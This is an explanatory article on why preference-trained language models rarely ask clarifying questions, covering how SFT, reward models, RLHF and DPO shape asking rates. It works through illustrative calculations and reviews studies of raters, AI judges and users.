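# Why preference-trained language models rarely ask clarifying questions

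## Clarifying questions and how preference training works

A clarifying question is one that a language model asks to find out what the user meant or wants before it answers or acts. Chat assistants rarely ask them. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) surveys several earlier attempts to train models to ask, yet still calls the behaviour scarce in practice. The usual explanation is preference training, in which a model learns to produce the replies that human or AI raters like best. According to this explanation, raters prefer replies that answer over replies that ask, so the model learns to answer. This may well be right, but some parts of the explanation have stronger evidence than others, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

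### One request, four possible replies

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) asked three commercial chat models "Who is the highest paid football player?" on 21 May 2024, and none asked which sport the user meant. Gemini named the American football quarterback Joe Burrow, at $55 million a year. GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, at around €200 million each. Claude 3 Sonnet named the soccer player Kylian Mbappé, at about €72 million.

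All three replies are direct answers, since each picks one reading of the request and answers it without asking which was meant. A hedged answer would have covered both readings, naming Burrow for American football and Ronaldo for soccer. A clarifying question would have been something like "Do you mean soccer or American football?", and a refusal would have declined to name anyone.

The football request is ambiguous, meaning that it has several readings. Ambiguous requests are one kind of underspecified request, which leaves out something the right answer depends on. "Book me a flight to Rome" has only one reading but is still underspecified because it lacks a date. Zhang and colleagues cite a count in which annotators judged about 56% of a large set of real Google queries to be ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sort the gaps, which are mostly ordinary, into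 types such as a missing year ("Who was the president?"), a name that several people share, and a missing country.

A clarifying question is not always the best reply to an ambiguous request. One of the prompts in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives a rule for choosing a reply based on what the model knows. The model should ask if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give, answer if it can reliably give only one, even if other readings exist, and abstain if it can give none. For a question about football salaries, a model that knows the salaries in both soccer and American football should ask which sport the user means, while a model that knows only the American ones should answer with those. The rule omits hedged answers, which Zhang and colleagues grant can serve the user better than a question when there are few readings. A low rate of asking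 is therefore a fault only where the model guesses, the guess matters, and a short question would have settled it.

### From base model to preference data

Every chat model begins as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model does little besides continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a base model that is prompted with "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if writing a quiz. The questions in a base model's output are therefore weak evidence of whether it would ask a user anything.

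Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this network into something that replies. Developers collect example replies and train the model to imitate them, using the same next-token objective as before but applying it to the reply and not to the prompt. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for later chat models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such examples and used roughly 13,000 prompts. Nobody compares replies at this stage, but the model already learns from the examples how often to ask. If the people who write them answer every request, the model learns to answer every request. Lambert describes a 2024 recipe, Tülu 3, whose million or so SFT examples came largely from other chat models, including GPT-4o, so a habit of answering could pass from one generation of models to the next.

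Preference data come after SFT. The model produces two or more replies to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the developers store the choice. Ouyang and colleagues gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, the chapter of his book on how developers collect such choices, makes several points that matter for clarifying questions:

- A "chosen" reply is only better than the alternatives on show. All of them may be wrong.
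- Raters often mark how strongly they prefer a reply, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain choice of one reply over the other before training.
- In a longer conversation the rater normally judges only the last reply.
- Many teams replace human raters with AI models, and outsiders do not know the mix behind the leading systems.

In single-turn rating, raters judge a reply without seeing how the conversation would continue, so a clarifying question gets no credit for the better answer it would have made possible.

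### From preferences to a reward

A reward model is a model trained on preference data to predict how highly raters would score a reply. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Since the raters supplied choices and not numbers, developers need a rule that connects the two, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of replies A and B to the same prompt, then

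P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Training adjusts the scores until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Solving the equation for the rewards gives the form that is more useful here, with P for the share of comparisons that A wins:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

When raters split evenly, the reward gap is zero. A four-to-one split gives a gap of ln 4, or 1.39, and a nineteen-to-one split gives 2.94. Only the gap matters, because adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change any probability. The gap depends on how often raters choose A, not on how strongly they prefer it. If 80% of raters find a direct answer marginally nicer than a question, the reward model learns the same gap as it would if that 80% found the question infuriating.

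### From a reward to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to change the chat model. In the version of Ouyang and colleagues, the SFT model writes replies to a further 31,000 or so prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring replies more likely. Left alone, this process would push the model towards whatever odd text happens to score best, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. The quantity to maximise is

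average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ old model),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the old model, here the SFT model. The number β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, and a small one gives the reward more pull.

This problem has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it in the following form, for any reply y to a given prompt:

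new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(y) / β) / Z.

Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Training reweights the probability the model already gave each reply according to that reply's reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this formula, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. They turned the formula around, so that the reward of a reply follows from the two models:

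r(y) = β × ln(new probability of y / old probability of y) + β × ln Z.

Nobody can compute Z in practice because it sums over every possible reply. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels. The resulting training objective contains only the model's own probabilities and the raters' choices. Each step makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the current model orders wrongly. RLHF and DPO can behave differently in practice, but the formula for the tuned model describes the ideal end point of both.

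### What the formula does to a model that sometimes asks

Suppose an SFT model responds to a certain underspecified request with a clarifying question 10% of the time and a direct answer the other 90%, and raters who compare the two prefer the direct answer in 80% of pairs. These numbers are illustrative.

The reward gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39 in favour of the direct answer. Only the gap matters, so we can set the question's reward to 0 and the answer's to 1.39. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the weight of the direct answer by exp(1.39) = 4, giving 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and leaves the question at 0.1. The total is 3.7, so the tuned model asks 0.1 / 3.7 = 2.7% of the time. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is exp(1.39 / 0.5) = 16, the weights are 14.4 and 0.1, and the asking rate drops to 0.7%. Other splits among the raters, with the same starting rate of 10%, give the following asking rates.

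| Pairs in which raters prefer the direct answer | Reward gap | Asking rate at β = 1 | Asking rate at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | 30.8% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

A preference shared by only four-fifths of raters is thus enough to make questions rare. Repeated training strengthens the effect. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2* how Meta refined its chat models through successive rounds of RLHF, collecting new preference data along the way. If each round started from the previous round's model and raters kept the same taste, the multiplier would apply again each time. At β = 1, the example model's rate of asking questions would fall from 10% to 2.7% and then to 0.7%.

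The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1 in their DPO runs. With the invented preferences above, that value would multiply the weight of the direct answer by 4 to the tenth power, a little over a million, and leave about one clarifying question in nine million replies. But the formula describes a perfectly trained model, and Zhang and colleagues stopped after at most two passes over their data.

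How often a preference-trained model asks clarifying questions depends on how often it asked before preference training, as well as on what raters prefer. An SFT model that asks 1% of the time will still ask 1% of the time after training on the choices of raters who are indifferent between asking and answering. Even if raters preferred the question in 80% of pairs, the rate would rise only to 3.9% at β = 1. A model that hardly ever asks may therefore have been trained on the choices of raters who dislike questions, or it may have rarely asked before preference training.

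The calculation also applies to one request at a time. Raters might reject questions about clear requests, where a question wastes the user's time, but welcome questions about ambiguous ones. Training with a reward model that had learned this difference would lower the asking rate on clear requests and raise it on ambiguous ones. A fall in the overall rate could then be an improvement.

### Three claims inside one explanation

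The common explanation for why chat models rarely ask contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Raters mark questions down. Shown a clarifying question and a direct answer to the same underspecified request, they pick the direct answer more often than not.
2. Training on those ratings lowers the rate at which the model asks.
3. This is the main reason why deployed models rarely ask.

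Researchers can use preference datasets and reward models to determine whether raters mark clarifying questions down, without testing a chat model. To show that preference training lowers the asking rate, they have to measure the same model before and after it, starting from the SFT model because a base model does not hold a conversation. Neither result would establish that preference training is the main reason models rarely ask. Even if raters dislike questions, the SFT model may already almost never ask them, leaving preference training little to reduce.

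The claim about the main reason is also harder to test now. In 2022 a developer could describe the whole recipe as SFT, a reward model and RLHF. By Lambert's account, the recipes of 2026 add long stretches of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and some then merge several specialist models into one. A reply that asks a question contains no answer to check, so this kind of reinforcement learning could discourage questions without any influence from raters.

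Some papers cited for the preference-training explanation are more cautious about it than the citations suggest. Zhang and colleagues introduce it with the words "We speculate". Su and Cardie argue that current training rewards replies that raters find helpful, and that models therefore learn to hide their doubts. But they tested ten finished models and compared none of them with an earlier stage of its own training, so their results fit the explanation but cannot distinguish preference training from SFT as the cause.

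### What a clarification rate counts

The clarification rate, the share of replies or turns that contain a clarifying question, has no agreed denominator. Su and Cardie used a judge model to label replies to 1,000 questions and counted every reply that contained a question, even if it also gave an answer. Their highest rate was about 5%, from Claude models on ambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues also used questions from AmbigQA but reported the average number of model turns, where 1 means the model never asks and 2 means it always does. One of their Llama 2 models averaged 1.56, so it asked for more information before answering about 56% of the questions. They had trained that model to ask, which explains most of the difference from 5%. But their automatic check also counted only replies that began with a fixed label, so a reply that answered first and then asked "or did you mean the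 NFL?" would count as a question for Su and Cardie and as a direct answer for Zhang and colleagues.

Some measures use a count or a score instead of a share. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives the average number of questions per completed task under one prompt: about six for a Mistral model, four for a Qwen model and two for a Gemma model. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole dialogues and deducts points for every extra turn, so asking more questions, which raises the first measure, can lower this one. One model, K2-Think V2, identified the user's intent fairly often but still earned a strongly negative score because it took too many turns.

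The clarification rate also depends on which requests are tested. A model that asks clarifying questions about one in five ambiguous requests, and never about clear ones, has a rate of 20% on a test set of ambiguous requests but 2% on ordinary traffic in which one request in ten is ambiguous. Such differences can account for the entire gap between two studies, so the reliable comparisons are those within one study, where the same researchers gave the same requests to several models, or to one model at several stages of training, and counted in the same way.

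## GPT-4 and incomplete requests: the case against judging one reply at a time

The usual explanation for why chat models rarely ask clarifying questions starts from the claim that raters mark questions down. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) explains why even well-meaning raters might do this. The researchers tested GPT-4 as part of a study of chatbots that recommend things. Their measurements are dated, since GPT-4 has had several successors, but their argument about what preference training optimises applies to any model trained on ratings of single replies.

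### Two objectives

Herlihy and colleagues treat a conversation as a decision problem with hidden information. The user has a goal, θ, and expresses it in a request, q, which may leave part of the goal out. The model sees q but not θ. It gives a reply, a, the user responds with a further message, o, and this goes on until the user stops. A policy is the rule by which the model picks a reply, given the conversation so far. The function U measures how much the conversation was worth to the user, and the best policy is the one that maximises

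average of U(θ, q, [a, o]*, a),

where [a, o]* stands for any number of rounds of reply and response, and the last a is the final reply. The average runs over the goals and requests of the people who use the chatbot. RLHF, as Herlihy and colleagues describe it, maximises something else:

average of U(θ, q, a).

Here the average covers goals and requests in the rating lab and no longer includes the rounds of conversation. Each change creates a gap between what training rewards and what users want.

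Without the rounds, the formula describes single-turn rating, in which a question gets no credit for the answer it leads to. Herlihy and colleagues add that raters who judge single turns are less likely to see conversations in which a model asks a question.

Using raters in place of users can cause a separate problem, because a rater has to guess what the user wanted and may guess differently from the people who send such requests. Raters may also value different things. For example, Herlihy and colleagues cite earlier work which observed that raters may like long, detailed replies more than users do, and point out that users have to read them. They add that raters may give the feedback they think the researchers expect.

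Neither formula determines the score a rater gives to a question. A rater who imagined the user's response and the model's next answer could score the question highly while still judging one reply. Herlihy and colleagues say only that raters "may" find an attempted answer, even a wrong or wordy one, more helpful than a question. Single-turn rating could therefore penalise questions, but whether it does depends on how real raters behave.

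### The football request with numbers

Suppose 60% of the people who ask "Who is the highest paid football player?" mean soccer and 40% mean American football. A right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one 0.2. Asking a clarifying question first leads to a right answer but reduces its value by 0.15 because it takes the user time and effort. All these numbers are illustrative.

Guessing soccer gives users an average value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Asking gives them 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, so asking is better for them.

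A rater who sees the same two replies but nothing after them scores the guess at 0.68, because it contains an answer that is probably right. The same rater gives the question 0.1 because it contains no answer. Since even a wrong answer gets 0.2, the rater would prefer the guess however unlikely it was to be right.

If p is the probability of the more likely reading, guessing is worth 0.2 + 0.8p, which equals the 0.85 that asking is worth when p = 0.8125. Above that probability, guessing is best for both the user and the rater, so training on single replies does no harm. Below it, the training pushes the model away from what the user would want.

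The mismatch between raters and users can do harm even without single-turn rating. Suppose a rater judges whole conversations and believes that 90% of people who ask about football mean the American game. Guessing American football seems worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 to this rater, more than the 0.85 from asking. But only 40% of actual users mean American football, so the guess is worth 0.52 to them on average. Zhang and colleagues tested judging replies by the later turns, which helps here only if those turns reflect what real users mean.

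### How often something important is missing

The conflict matters only if underspecified requests are common. Herlihy and colleagues formally define a request as underspecified if it doesn't determine the user's goal. That must be true of nearly every request, so they graded requests by how much the missing information matters. A request is critically underspecified if it is difficult to answer well without that information. A request with a minor gap can still be answered well, and a sufficient request has no important gap.

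Herlihy and colleagues applied these grades to OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations for training chat assistants. They drew 600 requests at random from those in English with at least three words and had GPT-4 label each one. It rated more than 23% as critically underspecified. In one of these, the user asked for good science and technology channels on YouTube that they had "probably not heard of", a request no model could satisfy without knowing what the user already watched. Many OpenAssistant users had experience with prompting, and the researchers suspect that beginners leave out more.

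The 23% estimate relies on GPT-4's labels, and a check in Herlihy and colleagues' appendix casts doubt on them. They created 1,200 artificial requests for films, gifts and house plants, each with four requirements, then removed some or all of the requirements from half of the requests. Requests left with at most one requirement counted as critical. GPT-4 recognised 28 of the 202 critical requests, or 14%, and only 1 of the 99 about films. Taken at face value, this would put the true share in OpenAssistant well above 23%.

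But the artificial grades are debatable. "I want a horror film" states one requirement out of four and so counts as critical, although most people could suggest a decent horror film without hearing more. GPT-4's grades may differ from the counting rule's because GPT-4 applied the definition sensibly. The check therefore doesn't show whether 23% is too high or too low, and the figure is best read as a rough sign that such requests are common.

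### GPT-4's default replies

Herlihy and colleagues then gave GPT-4 both the OpenAssistant requests and the artificial ones, with no special instructions, and sorted its replies. They called a reply clarifying if it asked one to three questions and an interrogation if it asked more. Neither label allows conditional answers, so a reply that covers several readings of the request counts as a hedge.

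GPT-4 mostly answered directly for both sets of requests and at every level of underspecification, by what Herlihy and colleagues call a large margin. It hedged and asked questions more often as more information went missing, but direct answers and hedges still dominated. The paper shows the results in charts without a table of shares, so their direction is clearer than their size.

GPT-4 also sorted the replies, and this time the check went better. It agreed with human labels on about 81% of 280 replies and found 29 of the 31 clarifying replies. It missed about a third of the hedges, so the boundary between hedges and other replies is imprecise. GPT-4's default output contained too few hedges, clarifying questions and interrogations to test the sorting on, so the researchers had to instruct it to write more.

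In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a prompt that would make Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produce a good-looking picture. By default, GPT-4 wrote a prompt for an image of particles spreading through a medium, apparently because it took "stable diffusion" to mean a physical process. When told to hedge, it offered three prompts, for a sunset over a lake, a surreal portrait and an abstract design. When told to ask, it asked what type of image, colours and themes the user had in mind.

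### The two-step film test

Sorting the replies shows what GPT-4 did but not whether asking would have served users better. To test that, Herlihy and colleagues set up a short exchange about films. Each user has four requirements (genre, release date, audience and running time) and reveals all, some or none of them in the opening request. For example, a user might want an adults-only horror film from the 1990s that runs under 90 minutes.

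GPT-4 received each request under one of three conditions:

- no special instruction;
- a "clarify" instruction, which told it always to ask about up to three of the most relevant missing factors;
- a "hedge" instruction, which told it to name the important missing factors and give a plausible response for each.

The instruction applied only to the first reply. If that reply recommended films, the exchange ended. If it asked questions, a simulated user answered them and GPT-4 replied once more without special instructions. To simulate the user, calls to a language model matched each question to one of the four requirements, and a template supplied the response. The simulated user revealed a requirement only if GPT-4 had asked about it, and it did not simulate impatience.

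A recommended film's score was the share of the four requirements it met, so a film that met three scored 0.75. A reply's score was the average of the scores of the films it recommended.

Clarifying replies scored zero at the first step because they made no recommendation, but they did much better at the second. The benefit was largest for critically underspecified requests. Hedges earned a score at the first step, but a lower one than direct answers. Herlihy and colleagues again report these results only as charts, without the average scores. They grouped the exchanges by what the first reply did rather than by the instruction GPT-4 received, because the instruction did not always produce the intended kind of reply. Each group therefore contains one kind of reply, but GPT-4's own behaviour partly determined which exchanges went into which group.

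Two features of the scoring favour asking. The score is an average over every film in a reply, which lowers it for hedged replies that cover several possibilities. If a hedged reply lists four films that meet four, two, one and one of the user's four requirements, it scores 0.5, less than a direct answer with a single film that meets three, even though the hedged reply includes a film that is exactly right. The exchange also ended as soon as GPT-4 recommended anything, so a user who got a poor film after a direct answer had no chance to say so, whereas asking first gave the model a second turn to get it right.

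The researchers also estimated the user's effort by counting the words in the first reply. Clarifying replies were the shortest on average at every level of underspecification. Direct answers to critically underspecified requests were the longest, padded with explanations and extended lists. This measure also favours clarifying questions, because it leaves out the effort of answering them, the wait, and the second reply that the user still has to read.

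In a follow-up, Herlihy and colleagues tried gentler instructions. Telling GPT-4 to ask itself whether it had enough information changed its behaviour very little. Telling it to ask about important missing factors, and otherwise to answer directly, worked better. With that instruction on the first turn and none on the second, GPT-4 got the best film scores on critically underspecified requests, and it moved back towards direct answers as requests became more complete. But on the least complete requests it favoured interrogation, asking more than three questions at a time. Herlihy and colleagues call it irrational for a user to put up with this, though their simulated user did.

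### When guessing is the better policy

A model that guesses may be serving its users well, and the football example shows when. If asking a question lowers the value of the exchange by c, and a wrong answer is worth w, then guessing beats asking when the probability of the likelier reading exceeds 1 − c / (1 − w). The table gives this threshold for a few values of c and w.

| Cost of a question | Wrong answer worth 0 | Wrong answer worth 0.2 | Wrong answer worth 0.6 |
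|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 94% | 88% |
| 0.15 | 85% | 81% | 63% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 63% | 25% |

Many requests have one reading that most people would choose, so a guess easily clears the threshold. The threshold is even lower when a wrong answer is still partly useful, such as a film that meets three of four requirements. If asking a question lowers a reply's value by 0.30 and a wrong answer is worth 0.6, a model facing two readings should never ask, because the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50%.

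The calculation so far also assumes that every user answers the question. If some users leave instead and get nothing, asking at p = 0.6 is worth 0.85 times the share who stay. When one user in five leaves, that falls to 0.68, the same as guessing. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume users are willing and able to answer, and do so truthfully. They add that for some users the better recommendation may not be worth the effort of answering. They cite studies in which people did engage with clarifying questions from search engines and older conversational systems, but leave testing this with LLM chatbots to future work.

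A user can also correct a wrong guess, which was not possible in the film test. If having to read and correct a wrong answer lowers the value of the right answer that follows by 0.25, guessing first is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90, better than the 0.85 from asking. This is probably the strongest argument for guessing, since only users who get a wrong answer are inconvenienced, while a question takes some effort from everyone. With these numbers, though, guessing stays ahead only if at least 77% of the users who get a wrong answer notice the mistake. Someone who wanted an NFL quarterback will notice a reply about Cristiano Ronaldo. The user who wanted a Stable Diffusion prompt would probably notice the particles, but a user who asks for a salary may not notice that the figure is last year's.

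A model can also hedge by answering several readings of the request at once. If each extra reading lowers the reply's value to the user by 0.05, a hedge that covers two readings is worth 0.95 and one that covers four is worth 0.85, the same as a question. Beyond four readings, a question is worth more. A rater who sees only the one reply can judge a hedge almost as well as the user can, because the right answer is already in it. Single-turn rating therefore doesn't inherently discourage hedges, which fits the suggestion by Herlihy and colleagues that RLHF encourages direct answers and hedges over questions.

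When a model should ask depends on the users and the subject, and Herlihy and colleagues proposed learning this from past conversations. Their method uses logs in which users rated whole conversations to estimate how well conversations turned out after each kind of first reply. For a new request, it finds the five most similar earlier ones and chooses the kind of reply that did best on them. In the film test, this scored above default GPT-4 and slightly above the instruction to ask only when needed. The simulated users provided little information about patience, but with real logs the method could learn to stop asking people who dislike questions.

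### What the study says about the cause

Herlihy and colleagues did not test whether ratings made GPT-4 reluctant to ask. They introduce this explanation with "We conjecture" in the abstract and again when discussing earlier work, but their wording is firmer elsewhere. In the conclusion they say that they explain how the problem "stems from the annotation process", and in their formulas they label GPT-4's default behaviour "RLHF", as if its source were settled. Their experiments used only the finished GPT-4, with no earlier stage of the model, no preference data, and no comparison with a model trained on different ratings.

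Their discussion also suggests that simple or complete requests may be over-represented in the training data, which could explain the lack of questions even if raters don't dislike them. A model could then go through preference training with few requests that were best answered with a question, and raters would have few chances to reward one. Fixing that would take different requests, while fixing a bias against questions would take different ratings or different raters.

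GPT-4 asked sensible questions when prompted to, with no change to its weights, so inability doesn't explain why it didn't ask by default. That default could have come from raters' choices, from example replies that always gave an answer, or from a shortage of incomplete requests in training. The raters' influence is the easiest to check, because researchers can look directly at which replies they chose.

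## What raters reward: questions in preference datasets

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) examined UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset in which an AI model rated the replies. It found a question in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the dispreferred ones. It also found that the assistant asked a question in only 11.83% of samples from UltraChat, a public set of example conversations for supervised fine-tuning.

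UltraFeedback records the taste of an AI rater, which may differ from human taste, so the two kinds of rater need separate evidence.

### How strong the UltraFeedback signal is

Shaikh and colleagues report that the odds of a reply containing a question are 0.160 for preferred replies and 0.225 for dispreferred ones, an odds ratio of about 0.71. Their chi-squared statistic of 484 is large mostly because the dataset is large. At these odds, it implies about 62,000 replies on each side. With 620 on each side, the same difference would give a statistic of 4.8, just past the usual threshold for significance.

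The pairs that matter most for training are those in which only one reply contains a question. Shaikh and colleagues do not report how often both replies contained one, but the two shares imply that the reply with the question lost at least 57% of the mixed pairs. The figure would be 57% if both replies never contained a question, 58% if questions appeared independently in the two replies, and 69% if both replies contained one in a tenth of all pairs.

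A 58% split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.34. Under the formula for the ideal tuned model, a model that asked questions 10% of the time before preference training would ask 7.3% of the time afterwards at β = 1 and 5.3% at β = 0.5. At the β of 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues used, the rate would fall to 0.4%. Taken at face value, the preference against questions in UltraFeedback is mild, and the model would almost stop asking them only if training put a small penalty on drifting.

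### Any question at all

The UltraFeedback count covers far more than clarifying questions. Shaikh and colleagues write that they "simply searched for questions", of which clarifying questions are a subset, and they give no rule for recognising a question. A closing "Would you like more detail?" would presumably count, as would a rhetorical question or a quiz the user had asked for. The same two percentages could therefore come from an AI rater that marks down empty closing offers but favours clarifying questions.

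Shaikh and colleagues separate clarifications, which check what the other person meant, from follow-ups, which ask for more about something already understood. They borrow a test for telling the two apart. If a question sounds awkward with "O.K." in front of it, it is probably a clarification. "O.K. Do you mean soccer?" sounds odd, while "O.K. Are you happy about the new job?" does not. They did not apply this distinction to the datasets.

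The count also doesn't control for the quality of the replies. If the weaker models that wrote UltraFeedback replies asked more questions than the stronger ones, a rater who cared only about quality would still reject replies with questions more often. Length can also skew the count in either direction. Longer replies have more room for a question, so a rater who likes length would tend to favour replies that contain one, which would partly hide any dislike of questions. But a reply that consists only of a clarifying question is short, and the same rater would mark it down for that.

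Shaikh and colleagues also give 18.35% as the share for both UltraFeedback as a whole and its dispreferred replies. With equal numbers of preferred and dispreferred replies, the overall share would be about 16%, so 18.35% probably describes only the dispreferred replies.

UltraChat contains no rater comparisons, yet its replies give a model trained to imitate them few examples of questions of any kind. The 11.83% figure is a share of whole samples, and a conversation can hold several replies, so the share of individual replies with a question could be even lower. This supports the suspicion that SFT makes questions rare before raters compare any responses.

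### AI judges of 2025

Newer studies compare AI raters with people on the same replies. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between two replies in 27,734 pairs that people had already voted on. They then looked for differences between the replies that correlated with winning.

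They first converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and subtracted one reply's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to reconstruct each difference from only four items on a fixed list of 32, so an item often corresponds to a recognisable contrast, such as answering versus refusing. GPT-5.1 described each item in words, and 18 descriptions held up when the researchers checked them on further pairs. Finally, they estimated how much each contrast changed a reply's chance of winning, holding length and the other contrasts constant.

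None of the contrasts that Wedgwood and colleagues discuss concerns clarifying questions, but the judges may still have cared about them. A list of 32 items has room only for common differences, and pairs where one reply asks for clarification are probably rare. The list also missed much of what influenced the judges. It predicted their choices with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while networks trained directly on the choices scored 0.81 to 0.84.

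In two relevant contrasts, all three AI judges favoured replies about concrete structures and measurable processes over replies that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. These contrasts seem to concern the advice in a reply (make a plan, or stay open to change) and may have little to do with whether the model admits that it is unsure, so they may not show that AI raters dislike doubt more than people do.

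The other contrast concerns refusals, which, like clarifying questions, don't contain an answer. The advantage of fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request over refusing it was about six percentage points smaller when GPT-5.1 and Claude were the judges than with human voters. So AI raters do sometimes prefer a reply with no answer, at least where safety is at stake. It is unknown whether they are also more tolerant of clarifying questions, such as which football the user meant.

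AI judges and people agreed on roughly 70% of the general pairs. On questions from two Reddit forums, one about academic life and one about the law, GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit voters only about 30% of the time, which is worse than chance. GPT-5.1 also chose replies from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. If a judge favours the style of its own model family, and that family seldom asks clarifying questions, its ratings could reinforce the habit, though Wedgwood and colleagues did not study this.

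A direct test would have an AI rater compare a clarifying question with a direct answer to the same underspecified request. Published tests of this kind are hard to find, apart from work on a reward model called Starling, which belongs with the attempts to change the labels.

### Human raters

Wedgwood and colleagues took their method from *What's in My Human Feedback?*, in which Movva and colleagues had used it on choices made by people. In that work, a contrast can be as specific as "uses emojis" or "answers directly without clarifying questions". *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a version of the same study, covers six widely used preference datasets. It found that five to ten concepts, including a dislike of uncertainty and of follow-up questions, account for much of the predictable part of raters' choices.

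This is the closest thing to direct evidence that human raters mark questions down. It improves on the UltraFeedback count because it starts from the differences between two replies to the same prompt. But it still shows only a correlation with losing. A reply that ends in a follow-up question may also be vaguer than its rival or leave part of the task undone, and if no concept on the list covers that fault, the analysis attributes the loss to the question. Raters who dislike follow-up questions also may not dislike clarifying ones. "Shall I also suggest a hotel?" can easily annoy someone who already has a finished itinerary, while "When are you travelling?", asked beforehand, gathers information needed to write one.

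Raters' preferences also vary with the setting. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users like informality and jokes, while the raters behind HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, and PRISM, an academic one, mark them down. Visitors to LMArena, a website where people vote between replies from two chat models, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. People who visit to see what the models can do may also have little patience for clarifying questions, though this is an inference from how they treat refusals. In Community Alignment, another of the datasets, the researchers predicted choices better when they allowed preferences to differ between raters, so even a single dataset may include both people who resent questions and people who don't mind them.

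The claim that human raters prefer direct answers over clarifying questions rests on patterns in data collected for other purposes. A simple experiment would settle the matter by showing people an underspecified request with one clarifying question and one competent direct answer, and asking which reply they prefer, without showing them what comes next. Published tests of this kind with human raters are hard to find, and there may be none.

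### How steady a rater's choice is

Such an experiment would also have to show that raters' choices express real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that ratings often don't. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or made one up on the spot from whatever was salient. They tested this on two datasets of human ratings. When they left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

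These were judgements about values, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. Choosing between a question and an answer fits neither case well. The rater has to imagine what the user would say and how the model would use it, and people seem to construct judgements like this as they go. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. A question gives no information, but it can make the user feel listened to.

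Raters sometimes change their minds when they judge the same replies again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chat models should use what they remember about a user, ten raters repeated their judgements three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices they had marked as only "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers dropped them from their tests of models.

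This random inconsistency cannot create a bias against questions. Suppose each rater has a settled preference but picks the other reply by accident one time in five. They would repeat their earlier choice 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, as in the repeat test. If 70% of such raters truly preferred the direct answer, the dataset would record 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. The reward gap would shrink from 0.85 to 0.49, so a real dislike of questions would look smaller than it is. Only errors that lean one way could create a false dislike, for instance if tired raters pick whichever reply looks more finished. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency in their datasets leans one way, but their finding concerns harm, not questions.

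### People who had to answer the questions

Studies can also show whether users resent being asked clarifying questions. If they do, raters who mark such questions down may simply be predicting that reaction.

Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, gave ten people with unexplained symptoms two versions of a Google health assistant. One answered at once and then asked questions, and the other had instructions to ask at least four questions before it answered. Eight of the ten preferred to wait for the answer, and one compared the experience to talking to a doctor. A second round tested a version that often buried its questions in long replies, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. Some had not noticed the questions or thought they were rhetorical. A simple count of questions, like the one in UltraFeedback, would include these even though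 users barely notice them.

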